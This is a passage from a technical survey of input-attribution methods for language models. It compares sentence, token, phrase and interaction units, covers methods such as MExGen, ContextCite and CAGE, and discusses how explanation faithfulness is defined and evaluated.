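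For BERT on IMDB, the two trained models had identical top sentences in 53% of reviews, but their top tokens were never identical. The trained and untrained models shared no top sentences in 49% of reviews and no top tokens in 8%. Sentences did better than tokens in eight of the 12 combinations of dataset and model on the first test, and in ten on the second. The four exceptions on the first test were all on Wiki. With Integrated Gradients, sentences still did better in most cases on the first test, but tokens did better in ten of 12 cases on the second.

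These figures need to be compared with chance, because the overlap expected by chance depends on the size of the sets. In a review with eight sentences, the top 25% is two sentences, and there are 28 possible pairs. For any given pair, 15 of the 28 share no sentence with it. Two pairs chosen at random would therefore have no sent
ence in common 54% of the time, close to the reported 49% for trained and untrained models. They would be identical only 4% of the time, far below the reported 53% for two trained models. This calculation is only an illustration, since the reviews vary widely in length.

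So the agreement between trained models is real, but the second test provides no evidence that sentence scores are better than random ones. The same problem affects the comparison with tokens. Two random quarters of a long list of tokens overlap by about 14% on this measure, and almost never by zero, while the median overlap for random choices from eight sentences is zero. Random scores would put sentences 14 percentage points below tokens, which would look like an advantage on the second test. The reported median differences on IMDB were −17, −16 and −11 points for three of the models, and +14 for RoBERTa.

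On Wiki, where articles average 117 sentences, the result reversed, and the sentence scores of two trained models agreed less than their token scores. This also suggests that the number of units matters more than anything special about sentences.

SHAP relies on random sampling, so Zafar and colleagues also measured how much its scores vary between runs on the same model and text. Over ten runs, direct sentence scores were more consistent than token scores in all 12 combinations. On IMDB, the median overlap was 62 to 67 points higher. This is unsurprising, because a ten-sentence review has only 1,024 subsets, within the sampling budget of 2,068. When they instead computed sentence scores by summing token scores, the sentence scores were less consistent than the token scores in eight of the 12 combinations, so the gain in stability came from scoring sentences directly.

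Direct scores also did better in a removal test. Zafar and colleagues removed units, starting with the highest-scored, until the prediction changed. For BERT on IMDB, this meant removing 61% of the text with direct SHAP scores and 68% with summed ones, and direct scores required less removal in all 12 combinations. With token scores, it meant removing only 15%, but that comparison is uneven because removing a sentence also removes all its unimportant words.

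### Do highlighted sentences help people?

In their human study, Zafar and colleagues asked crowdworkers to classify texts with no highlights, with the top tokens highlighted, or with the top sentences highlighted. Highlights covered about 10% of the text in both cases, which meant cutting some sentences short. They collected 2,150 answers for IMDB and 1,950 for Wiki.

| | No highlights | Tokens | Sentences |
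|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Wiki accuracy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Wiki time for 50 texts (seconds) | 2,292 | 3,134 | 2,047 |

Accuracy was higher with sentences than with tokens on both datasets, but neither difference was significant at the paper's threshold of 0.017. Zafar and colleagues had lowered the threshold from 0.05 because they were comparing three pairs of conditions. The p-values for tokens against sentences were 0.03 on IMDB and 0.10 on Wiki. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless call sentence explanations significantly more effective.

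On IMDB, the three conditions differed significantly overall (p = 0.001), and people were most accurate without highlights. Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only on hard tasks. The Wiki results are consistent with this, but the overall difference between conditions was not significant (p = 0.19). The crowdworkers judged the true label of each text, so the study measured how useful the highlights were rather than how well they explained the model.

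### Scores for nested phrases

An attribution method can score words, phrases and the whole sentence together instead of using one size of unit. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the benefit with "not interesting" in a negative review. Occlusion gives "interesting" a negative score here, as it did "good" in the film example. Nested scores can show that "interesting" is positive by itself and that "not interesting" is negative, which is how a reader would describe the phrase.

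Jin and colleagues require phrase scores to be non-additive and context independent. Non-additivity means a phrase's score may differ from the sum of its words' scores. Context independence means the score should not depend on the words around the phrase. Otherwise the score of "interesting" in "not interesting" would already include the effect of "not".

Their simplest method, sampling and occlusion, keeps the phrase and replaces the neighboring words with alternatives from a language model. It then measures the effect of the phrase in each new context and takes the average:

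$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f(p,c_k)-f(\varnothing,c_k)\bigr]$$

Here p is the phrase, c_k is the k-th sampled context, and ∅ stands for the padding tokens that replace the phrase. Jin and colleagues used 20 samples and replaced ten words around the phrase.

In the film example, the effect of "good" was +0.30 after "not" and −0.45 without it. If one sampled context in ten contains a negation, the average effect of "good" is −0.375. A nested display would show −0.375 for "good" and 0.40 for "not good", if the phrase has the same effect in its sampled contexts as in the film example.

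Jin and colleagues compared phrase scores with the human sentiment ratings that a film-review dataset provides for every phrase. For BERT, the correlation was 0.66 with sampling and occlusion, 0.60 with a gradient-based version of SHAP and 0.41 with plain occlusion. For an older recurrent network, the correlations were 0.56, 0.54 and 0.49, in the same order. People also ranked the new explanations higher when judging which would make them trust the model. Both results concern plausibility, since neither human ratings nor trust shows what the model used.

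Context independence also makes the score of "good" an average over many similar sentences, most of which the model never received as input. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore describes the model's general behavior. Such a description is more useful for learning how a model handles negation than for learning why it misjudged a particular review.

Another limitation of nested phrases is that they usually consist of adjacent words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, give the example "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", where "Even" and "sorrow" belong together but are not adjacent. Their method builds a tree that can join distant words, and it took about half as long as sampling and occlusion. It saves part of this time by removing each word once instead of doing the full Shapley calculation. This is occlusion, so it can miss redundant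 words.

### Scores for interactions

The dividend of 0.75 for "not" and "good" is an interaction score, which measures the combined effect of words beyond their separate effects. A list of such scores explains the film sentence better than any set of scores with one number per word. "Good" makes the review less negative, "not" has little effect alone, and the combination makes it strongly negative.

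Checking every group of words is difficult because there are so many. A text of 100 words has about 75 million groups of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, to choose which words to mask, so it can identify the important groups from relatively few outputs. It handles about 1,000 units, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods.

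Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, which hides the double negative. SPEX scores the two words as a pair. To compare methods more broadly, they measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output on randomly masked versions of the text. SPEX improved on single-unit scores by up to 20% for DistilBERT (2019) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (2024).

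SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text of 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this by a factor of about ten. If a large group of units interacts strongly, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In DistilBERT and an image-text model, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one unit from one of the strongest interactions were also among the strongest. Decision trees are good at learning this kind of pattern, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the model and then extracts the interactions from the trees. The method also gave more accurate predictions than single-unit scores for two Llama 3 models (2024) answering questions.

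These gains make explanations harder to read. In tests on film reviews and image captions, Butler and colleagues needed about 200 interaction terms per input to match the accuracy of the full explanation. A person can't take in 200 overlapping groups of words at a glance, as they can a heatmap. The accuracy measure also relies on randomly masked text, which is less natural than text with a whole sentence missing.

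### Comparing tokens, token pairs and span pairs

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations based on single tokens, interactions between tokens, and interactions between spans. They used two tasks with two-part inputs. In SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in FEVER it checks a claim against evidence. If the two sentences are "A man playing guitar on stage" and "A man playing banjo on the floor", which contradict each other, a token explanation might highlight "guitar", a token-pair explanation would link "guitar" to "banjo", and a span-pair explanation would link longer pieces of the two sentences.

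Sun and colleagues computed each kind of explanation for BERT and BART (2019) using Shapley values, attention and Integrated Gradients, which gave 12 comparisons. Because a pair of spans contains more than one token, they adjusted the number of top-scored items so that each kind of explanation selected the same number of tokens.

| Test | Best kind of explanation, out of 12 comparisons |
|---|---|
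| Removing the selected tokens changes the prediction | tokens in 7, token pairs in 5 |
| Keeping only the selected tokens preserves the prediction | span pairs in 7, tokens in 3 |
| The explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answers | span pairs in 9 |

Span pairs thus did best when the model was given only the selected text, but never when that text was removed. Sun and colleagues attribute both results to the extra words in spans, which make the text more coherent but do not contribute to the prediction. On FEVER, though, pairs of either kind struggled to beat randomly chosen tokens at preserving the prediction.

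Both kinds of pairs also agreed better than single tokens with the words human annotators had marked, and single tokens often did worse than random selection. But the annotators had marked interactions between the two parts of the input, which favors explanations built from pairs. In the third test, span pairs raised the second model's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, by up to 7.9 points. That model stood in for a human reader, so the result is only indirect evidence that spans help people.

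Sun and colleagues call for methods that combine the strengths of tokens and spans. They did not test larger generative models because of the computing power required. They also scored each pair of spans by averaging the scores of its token pairs, so their results don't show how well spans would do if scored directly.

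## Units for long prompts and generated text

A prompt to a current language model may contain a long report, several retrieved documents or a conversation with dozens of turns. Even occlusion, which needs only one run per unit, would take thousands of runs to score every token in such a prompt. The output is also a text, such as a summary or an answer, and it has to be reduced to a number before an attribution method can explain it.

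Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, address both problems with a framework called MExGen.

### Turning the output into a number

If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the log-probability of the original response, as Captum does, but divides it by the number of tokens in the response. The token count is the same for every altered prompt, so dividing by it does not change the ranking of units.

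Many commercial models return only text, without log-probabilities. For these models, MExGen has the model write a new output for each altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original. One such measure, BERTScore, compares the embeddings of the two texts' tokens. Log-probability instead measures how likely the model is to repeat its original output when given the altered prompt. In the experiments, log-probability ranked units clearly differently from the similarity measures. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because its rankings did well on all three measures they used for testing.

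### From sentences to phrases

MExGen first divides the prompt into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. To find phrases, it uses a parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. It cuts the tree into branches of at most ten words and then rejoins some fragments, such as "to" and "the store". Users can exclude text they don't want to score, such as the question that follows a passage.

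Next, MExGen scores the larger units using a method whose cost grows only in proportion to their number. Besides occlusion, there are two options:

- C-LIME is a restricted version of LIME. In the experiments it used ten runs per unit and removed at most three units at a time.
- L-SHAP approximates Shapley values using only nearby units. It considered two neighbors on each side and removed at most two of the four along with the unit itself. This gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 comparisons per unit, however long the text is.

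L-SHAP's restriction matters when a document repeats information. If the second and twentieth sentences both state the answer, both score about zero because L-SHAP never removes them together. Occlusion would give the same result. C-LIME can remove both at once, but does so in few of its runs.

Finally, MExGen splits the top-scoring sentences into smaller units, leaves the others whole, and scores the resulting mixed set. For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences, chosen by the absolute size of their scores, and for question answering they split only one.

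Suppose a document has 30 sentences of 25 words each. C-LIME needs 300 runs to score the sentences. Splitting three of them into four phrases each leaves 27 sentences and 12 phrases, which take another 390 runs. The total is 690, compared with 7,500 for scoring all 750 words.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on DistilBART (2020), Flan-T5-Large (2022) and Flan-UL2 (2023), using deletion tests, which remove the highest-scored text and measure how much the output changes. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, in all five combinations of model and dataset. The margin ranged from large (14.7 against 10.7) to small (31.7 against 30.7). With DistilBART, even occlusion on MExGen's units beat PartitionSHAP. The units themselves may have helped, or removing a few units at a time may be an advantage in a deletion test, which also starts by removing only a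 few.

The benefit to readers is less clear. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred the mixed units and 44% preferred sentences alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### What refinement can miss

*CafGa* objects that MExGen can fail to pinpoint important text outside the highest-scoring units. MExGen scores every sentence but doesn't score the parts of low-scoring ones separately. It can therefore miss important text in a sentence whose parts have opposite effects that cancel out, or in two contract clauses that state the same deadline.

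MExGen lets users choose which sentences to split, but this helps only if they already suspect the right one. One check that takes little compute is to remove all the low-scoring sentences at once. If the output changes substantially, some of them mattered.

### Units chosen by the user

Captum, the software library used earlier for the "Palm Coast" example, lets users define the units themselves. Miglani and colleagues turn the sentence about Dave into a template whose five units are his name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. The remaining words stay fixed and receive no scores. Users can also group units that belong together, even if they are far apart. "Dave" and "His" can then change together to "Sarah" and "Her", which avoids testing the model on a mismatched pair.

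A unit can also be a whole example in a prompt. Miglani and colleagues showed a model four short reviews with their correct labels, then asked it to classify a clearly positive film review. They computed Shapley values for the answer "Positive", using a prompt without examples as the baseline. All four examples had negative scores. The lowest, −0.28, belonged to "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", although its label was "Positive". Such scores are useful for editing prompts, since people usually add or delete whole examples.

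*CafGa*'s tool lets users adjust the units after seeing a first explanation. In one case, GPT-4o mini (2024) advised against a steak tartare restaurant for a customer who avoids raw meat. Sentence scores highlighted the two relevant sentences but did not show whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the only dish. The user then made phrases such as "signature and only dish" separate units, and these received high scores. The explanation's result on a deletion test rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

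The tool estimates the model's output by running each altered prompt ten times and calculating the proportion of answers that contain a chosen word, here "no". With only ten answers, the standard error of this proportion can reach 0.16, so small differences between scores may be noise.

In a small study, ten people created explanations with the tool, and four experts compared them with automatic ones. The experts found the human-made explanations most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. These judgments measure plausibility, and users can make an explanation seem more plausible by redrawing custom units until the heatmap matches their expectations. The tool displays deletion-test results to guard against this, but a user who keeps whichever units give the best result has fitted the explanation to the test.

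### Scoring sentences from random removals

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates the scores of all sentences from one set of random removals. *Tokengeist*, which uses ContextCite for comparison, describes how it works. Each run randomly keeps some sentences and removes the others, then records the probability p that the model gives to the part of its response under study. ContextCite converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a model that adds up effects. It then fits a sparse linear model, meaning one in which most weights are zero. In its standard form, the fit minimizes

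$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl(g_k-b-\sum_j w_j z_{kj}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$$

Here g_k is the converted probability in run k, z_kj is 1 if sentence j was present and 0 if not, and b is a constant. The weight w_j is the attribution score of sentence j. If the linear model is accurate, removing a sentence with a score of 2.2 would lower a probability of 0.90 to about 0.50.

Random removals handle redundancy better than occlusion does. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two sentences is present, and 0 otherwise. Occlusion gives both sentences a score of zero. If each run keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, the average output is 1 when the first sentence is present and 0.5 when it is absent. Without the penalty λ, the fit therefore gives each sentence a score of 0.5. With enough runs, these unpenalized weights are the Banzhaf values described earlier.

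The penalty allows fewer runs than there are sentences, but only by assuming that few sentences matter. The comparison in *Tokengeist* used 64 runs per explanation on one set of conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and ordinary regression cannot determine 77 weights from 64 measurements. The penalty sets many weights to zero, so a zero score is weak evidence that a sentence had no effect. Each explanation still took 9.5 seconds, compared with about 0.2 seconds for averaging the model's attention weights.

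*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* presents a method that does nearly all its computation during training. It first uses a collection of the target model's responses to train a small model that scores how well prompt sentences and response sentences fit together. It then uses this model to train a second network, which identifies the influential prompt sentences. Training takes 20,000 queries to the target model, and later explanations take none. The version of LIME in the comparison needed 1,000 queries per prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

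The new method was somewhat less faithful than LIME. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The researchers measured how much better the model preserved a given sentence's content when it received only the selected facts than when it received only the others. The difference was 0.108 for the new method and 0.131 for LIME. When they measured the probability of the original wording instead, the gap between the methods was much larger, with 0.124 for the new method and 0.421 for LIME. This may be because the trained network never runs the target model on an altered version of the prompt it explains, so it can only apply patterns learned from other responses.

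### Reasoning traces

A model that reasons step by step reads its own earlier steps when it writes the answer. An explanation limited to direct influence can therefore miss a prompt sentence that mattered only through an intermediate step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* introduces CAGE, a method for tracing these indirect effects.

CAGE starts from any attribution method that scores how much each earlier token influenced each generated token. It groups the tokens into sentences and averages the token scores for each pair of sentences. For methods that remove text, it instead removes whole sentences and uses the resulting scores directly. It then replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to one.

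Suppose a prompt has two sentences, and the model writes one reasoning step and then an answer. The scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Influence on | Prompt sentence 1 | Prompt sentence 2 | Reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

By direct influence alone, the second prompt sentence matters three times as much as the first. CAGE adds the influence that passes through the reasoning step. The first sentence gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and the second gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, which reverses the order. For longer traces, CAGE adds up every path. If A is the matrix of direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total influences are

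$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

As with words, averaging token scores can rank a short sentence above a long one when adding them would rank the long one higher. The energy-based study added token scores for the token-level methods it tested, so its sentence scores are not directly comparable with CAGE's.

CAGE did better than direct influence alone in all 120 comparisons based on deletion tests, which covered Llama 3 (2024) and Qwen 3 (2025) models with three to eight billion parameters. The average improvement was 11% to 16%, depending on the set of experiments. Another test used math problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." It counted how many of the original sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit, and CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This second test is weaker evidence, because the padding is easy to ignore and a model may not rely equally on every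 sentence of a problem.

Because CAGE discards negative scores, it also cannot show that a sentence made the answer less likely. The researchers discard them because negative values can change sign repeatedly along a path and cancel real influence. On Qwen 3 8B, keeping negative scores and leaving out the rescaling worsened the deletion-test result from 0.186 to 0.214 (lower is better). Direct influence alone gave about 0.24.

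### Conversations

The method in *Tokengeist* traces influence through conversations in a similar way, but reports whole turns. It scores the sentences in earlier turns and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. It then selects up to three turns and repeats the process for any that the assistant wrote, until it reaches text that the user or the system supplied. When it reaches a tool's result, such as the output of a database search, it continues from the turn in which the assistant called the tool.

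In one example, an airline's assistant promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. Direct attribution gives the highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Repeated tracing leads to the customer's stated health reason and, through a database record, to the user ID given at the start of the conversation.

The earlier comparison of sentences and words as units, in which the better choice depended on the attribution method, was a small experiment. It covered 62 passages to explain from ten ConFETTI conversations and 60 from ten TauBench conversations. Both datasets consist of conversations in which an assistant uses tools. The table gives the difference in F1 score for recovering the links between turns, on a scale from 0 to 1:

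| Method | Dataset | Better unit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | ConFETTI | sentence | 0.16 |
| Average attention | TauBench | sentence | 0.13 |
| AT2 | ConFETTI | sentence | 0.11 |
| AttnTrace | TauBench | word | 0.07 |

AT2, which learns how to weight the model's attention, gave mixed results on TauBench. AttnTrace combines attention from many runs on random parts of the conversation. It found the original sources of information far more often on TauBench with words than with sentences, a difference of 0.28. But even with sentences, it took about 3 seconds for a single pass on ConFETTI, and using words requires far more runs.

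These results measure agreement with reference links that language models produced and people partly checked. *Tokengeist* acknowledges that such links don't reveal the model's internal causes. The unit that scores best in this experiment therefore best recovers a sensible account of where information came from, but it may not be the most faithful to those causes.

### Citations

In many systems, the model cites its sources as it writes. These citations are a different kind of attribution because they are part of the model's output and don't measure what influenced it. A model can cite a passage that supports its claim without having used that passage to produce the claim. Designers still have to choose a unit for the citations, such as sentences, paragraphs or whole documents.

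*Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had four models answer 585 questions with citations. Another model judged whether the cited chunks were relevant and whether together they supported each statement. Citation quality was usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences, while answer correctness hardly changed with chunk size. One reason may be that a single sentence often depends on its neighbors, for example when it refers to a person only as "he".

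Chunk size also changed how the models ranked. Among statements with 16 to 31 cited sentences, the scores with two-sentence chunks were 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B (2024), 0.398 for Llama-3.3-70B (2024) and 0.393 for GPT-OSS-120B (2025). With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than the 8B model. The 8B model's lead with two-sentence chunks is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the 70B model's score (0.220 to 0.614) includes the 8B model's score.

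Part of the advantage of larger chunks may also come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, but their precision measure counts a chunk as correct if it contains any relevant information. If only one of eight cited sentences is relevant, precision is 1 when they are cited as a single chunk and 1/8 when they are cited separately. Their recall measure avoids this problem by judging all the cited text together.

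The statements being compared may also differ in difficulty. A model needs eight citations to cite eight sentences with single-sentence chunks, but only one with eight-sentence chunks. In the group with 8 to 15 cited sentences, Llama-3.3-70B produced 339 statements with the smaller chunks and 1,077 with the larger ones. A claim for which a model cites eight or more separate sentences is probably harder to support than one for which it cites a single passage.

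## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. A heatmap of attribution scores, like a citation, can point to text that would justify the output even though the model relied on something else.

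### Why plausibility is not enough

Suppose a sentiment classifier is trained on film reviews from two websites. One publishes mostly positive reviews and prints film titles in capitals, while the other publishes mostly negative ones and doesn't. The classifier learns to rely on the capitals. For one positive review, an explanation highlights "superb" and "moving". This explanation is plausible, because those words make the review positive. But deleting both words leaves the output unchanged, while putting the title in lower case reverses it. A faithful explanation would highlight the title, though many readers would mistake that for a fault in the attribution method.

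Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than an obviously bad one.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgment. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human rationales doesn't help either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show what went wrong.

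Better decisions by users are not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the heatmaps that highlight punctuation and would make better decisions, although no heatmap reflects what the model did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats this kind of benefit as a separate quality, called utility.

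*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared faithfulness and plausibility on a dataset in which people had marked the words that explain how two sentences are related. For each of three generative models, the correlation between an explanation's result on a faithfulness test and its overlap with the marked words was below 0.04 in absolute value. The sample of about 400 examples per model was large enough to detect a strong correlation, but not necessarily a weak one.

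### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody can observe a model's "reasoning process" directly, so researchers test for properties they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests but did not endorse those assumptions.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This seems right for two programs that compute 2(a + b) and 2a + 2b. They agree on every input, so a method that scored a and b differently in the two programs would be responding to how someone wrote the code. But the assumption fails for the film classifier, because a second classifier that reads the words could agree with it on every review from the two websites, and a faithful method should still explain the two differently. Experiments can only check agreement on a test set, which is much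 weaker than agreement on every possible input.

The problem also arises with ordinary training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that if equally good models rely on two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking of those inputs can be faithful to both. Averaging the scores over many models makes them more stable, but the average may not describe the model people actually use.

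The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If "film" is changed to "movie" in "The film was not good" and the classifier's output is still "negative", it probably relied on "not good" both times, so the attribution scores should barely change. But the assumption can fail, for example when a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains either a title in capitals or the word "superb". Two versions of a review, each with only one of these cues, would both be labeled positive for different reasons.

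The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. It holds for a classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word, but not for the classifier in the "not good" example, where "good" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.45 on its own and raises it by 0.30 after "not". Researchers rely on this assumption in deletion tests when they remove the highest-scored words together and expect a large change.

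### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers have mostly used these assumptions to prove methods unfaithful, which takes only one counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong somewhere. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

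They left the exact measure to others. Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions (ways of changing the input or the model's internal state) and a tolerance ξ. If Δ is the actual change in the output after an intervention and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict, every intervention in the set must satisfy

$$|\Delta-\hat{\Delta}|\le\xi$$

For the "not good" example, the predicted change is the sum of the scores of the removed words:

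| Removed | Actual fall | Occlusion predicts | Error | Shapley predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.075 | 0.375 |
| "not" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| both | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 |

Occlusion is perfectly faithful when we remove either word alone, and Shapley values are when we remove both. If the set includes all three removals and the tolerance is 0.4, only Shapley values pass. So it makes little sense to call either method faithful without naming the interventions.

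Madsen and colleagues add a second condition, that training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs, because its response to unfamiliar text may be poor evidence of how it handles normal text. This condition favors their own approach, which trains language models on masked text.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a less formal standard for models' written explanations. Seeing a faithful explanation should make an observer better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions. This standard can also apply to attribution scores, and the imaginary system that highlights random words would fail it, however useful it was.

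### Logic traps

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three mistakes in how researchers evaluate attribution methods and illustrates each with an experiment on small models.

One mistake is to treat human rationales as the correct explanation. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a multiple-choice reading dataset, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time, usually with a fall in confidence of less than 0.1. A person needs the question, so a human rationale would reflect it, but a faithful explanation of this model might not. The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the questions, though, since they may have been redundant.

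Another mistake is to use one attribution method to judge another. A deletion test that removes a single word is the same calculation as occlusion, so it is no surprise if occlusion does well on it. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on a BERT sentiment classifier. Besides occlusion, they used Marg, which averages over replacement words suggested by BERT, and HEDGE, which scores a span by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding tokens. Higher is better in every column:

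| Method | Delete high-scored words | Replace high-scored words | Pad low-scored words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that such tests measure how similar two methods are instead of measuring faithfulness, and that researchers should not use them to compare methods. This seems too strong, since occlusion is the best of the three at finding words whose deletion changes the output. But that alone does not make it the most faithful method.

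In newer models, too, measured faithfulness depends on how the other tokens are removed. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens ranked highest by an explanation and checked how often they preserved the prediction better than random tokens did. For attention scores from a Llama 3.2 model (2024), the top-ranked tokens did better 86.4% of the time when the other tokens were deleted, but only 42.6% of the time when tokens from other examples replaced them.

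The third mistake is to call a method unreliable because its scores change when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. This conclusion depends on the prediction assumption, but the model's reasoning may have changed even though its prediction did not. In a task with two classes, even random reasoning would give the same answer half the time.

To show this without relying on an attribution method, Ju and colleagues built a model in two stages. The first stage selects about 20% of the words in a film review, and the second stage receives only those words. They then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection as much as possible. When they changed 10% of the words, 31.8% of the reviews had a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection. When they changed 20% of the words, the figure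 was 50.5%.

These are worst cases from a deliberate search, so ordinary rewording probably has less effect. The first stage also reads the whole review, so words outside the selection can still influence the result. But the second stage based the same answer on different words, and a faithful method should show that. Ju and colleagues suggest running consistency tests on models trained to resist such attacks, and leaving out predictions with low confidence.

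### Do the assumptions fail for large language models?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that all three of Jacovi and Goldberg's assumptions fail for large language models. Their opinion paper is about self-explanations, in which a model describes in words why it gave an answer. Only part of the argument applies to attribution scores.

They object to the model assumption because the same model can give different outputs for the same prompt. This matters less for attribution scores, which usually explain a probability or logit that the model computes before it samples a token. One could also restate the assumption in terms of probabilities. The objection does apply to methods that only have access to generated text, such as MExGen when it compares the wording of outputs, because the output can change for reasons unrelated to the text that was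 removed.

They argue against the prediction assumption by pointing out that a change as small as a missing comma can alter the answer. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, the accuracy of three 2024 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, varied by 18 to 29 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was no more robust than the 8-billion-parameter version.

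Other evidence suggests that the way answers are scored exaggerates this sensitivity. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. For Gemma 2 (2024) on a set of science questions, the standard deviation in accuracy across templates was 0.28 when they compared the probabilities of the answer options, but 0.005 when another language model judged the written answers. This is less reassuring for attribution than for self-explanations, because attribution methods often explain these unstable probabilities.

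A changed answer doesn't by itself contradict the prediction assumption, which allows different reasoning behind different decisions. However, two prompts that look alike to a person can be very different for the model. The same problem arises in attribution, where deleting a word also changes the spacing, punctuation and length of the text, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning.

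A model that ignores the input and answers from memory can still satisfy the linearity assumption, though Herrewijnen and colleagues use this possibility to argue against the assumption. If a prompt includes an encyclopedia article about Paris and asks for the capital of France, deleting the article will probably change nothing. Every sentence in the article can then have an independent contribution of zero, and occlusion would correctly give these sentences scores near zero. The display can still mislead readers, because software that rescales scores so that the highest one is always dark will highlight something in the article anyway.

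Their paper also raises problems specific to self-explanations. For example, asking a model to explain itself can change its answer. Attribution methods avoid this problem because they don't ask the model for an explanation.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, without further assumptions about the model, users cannot reliably use the scores of some popular methods to answer questions such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

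The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes values outside the small range that the user cares about.
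- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

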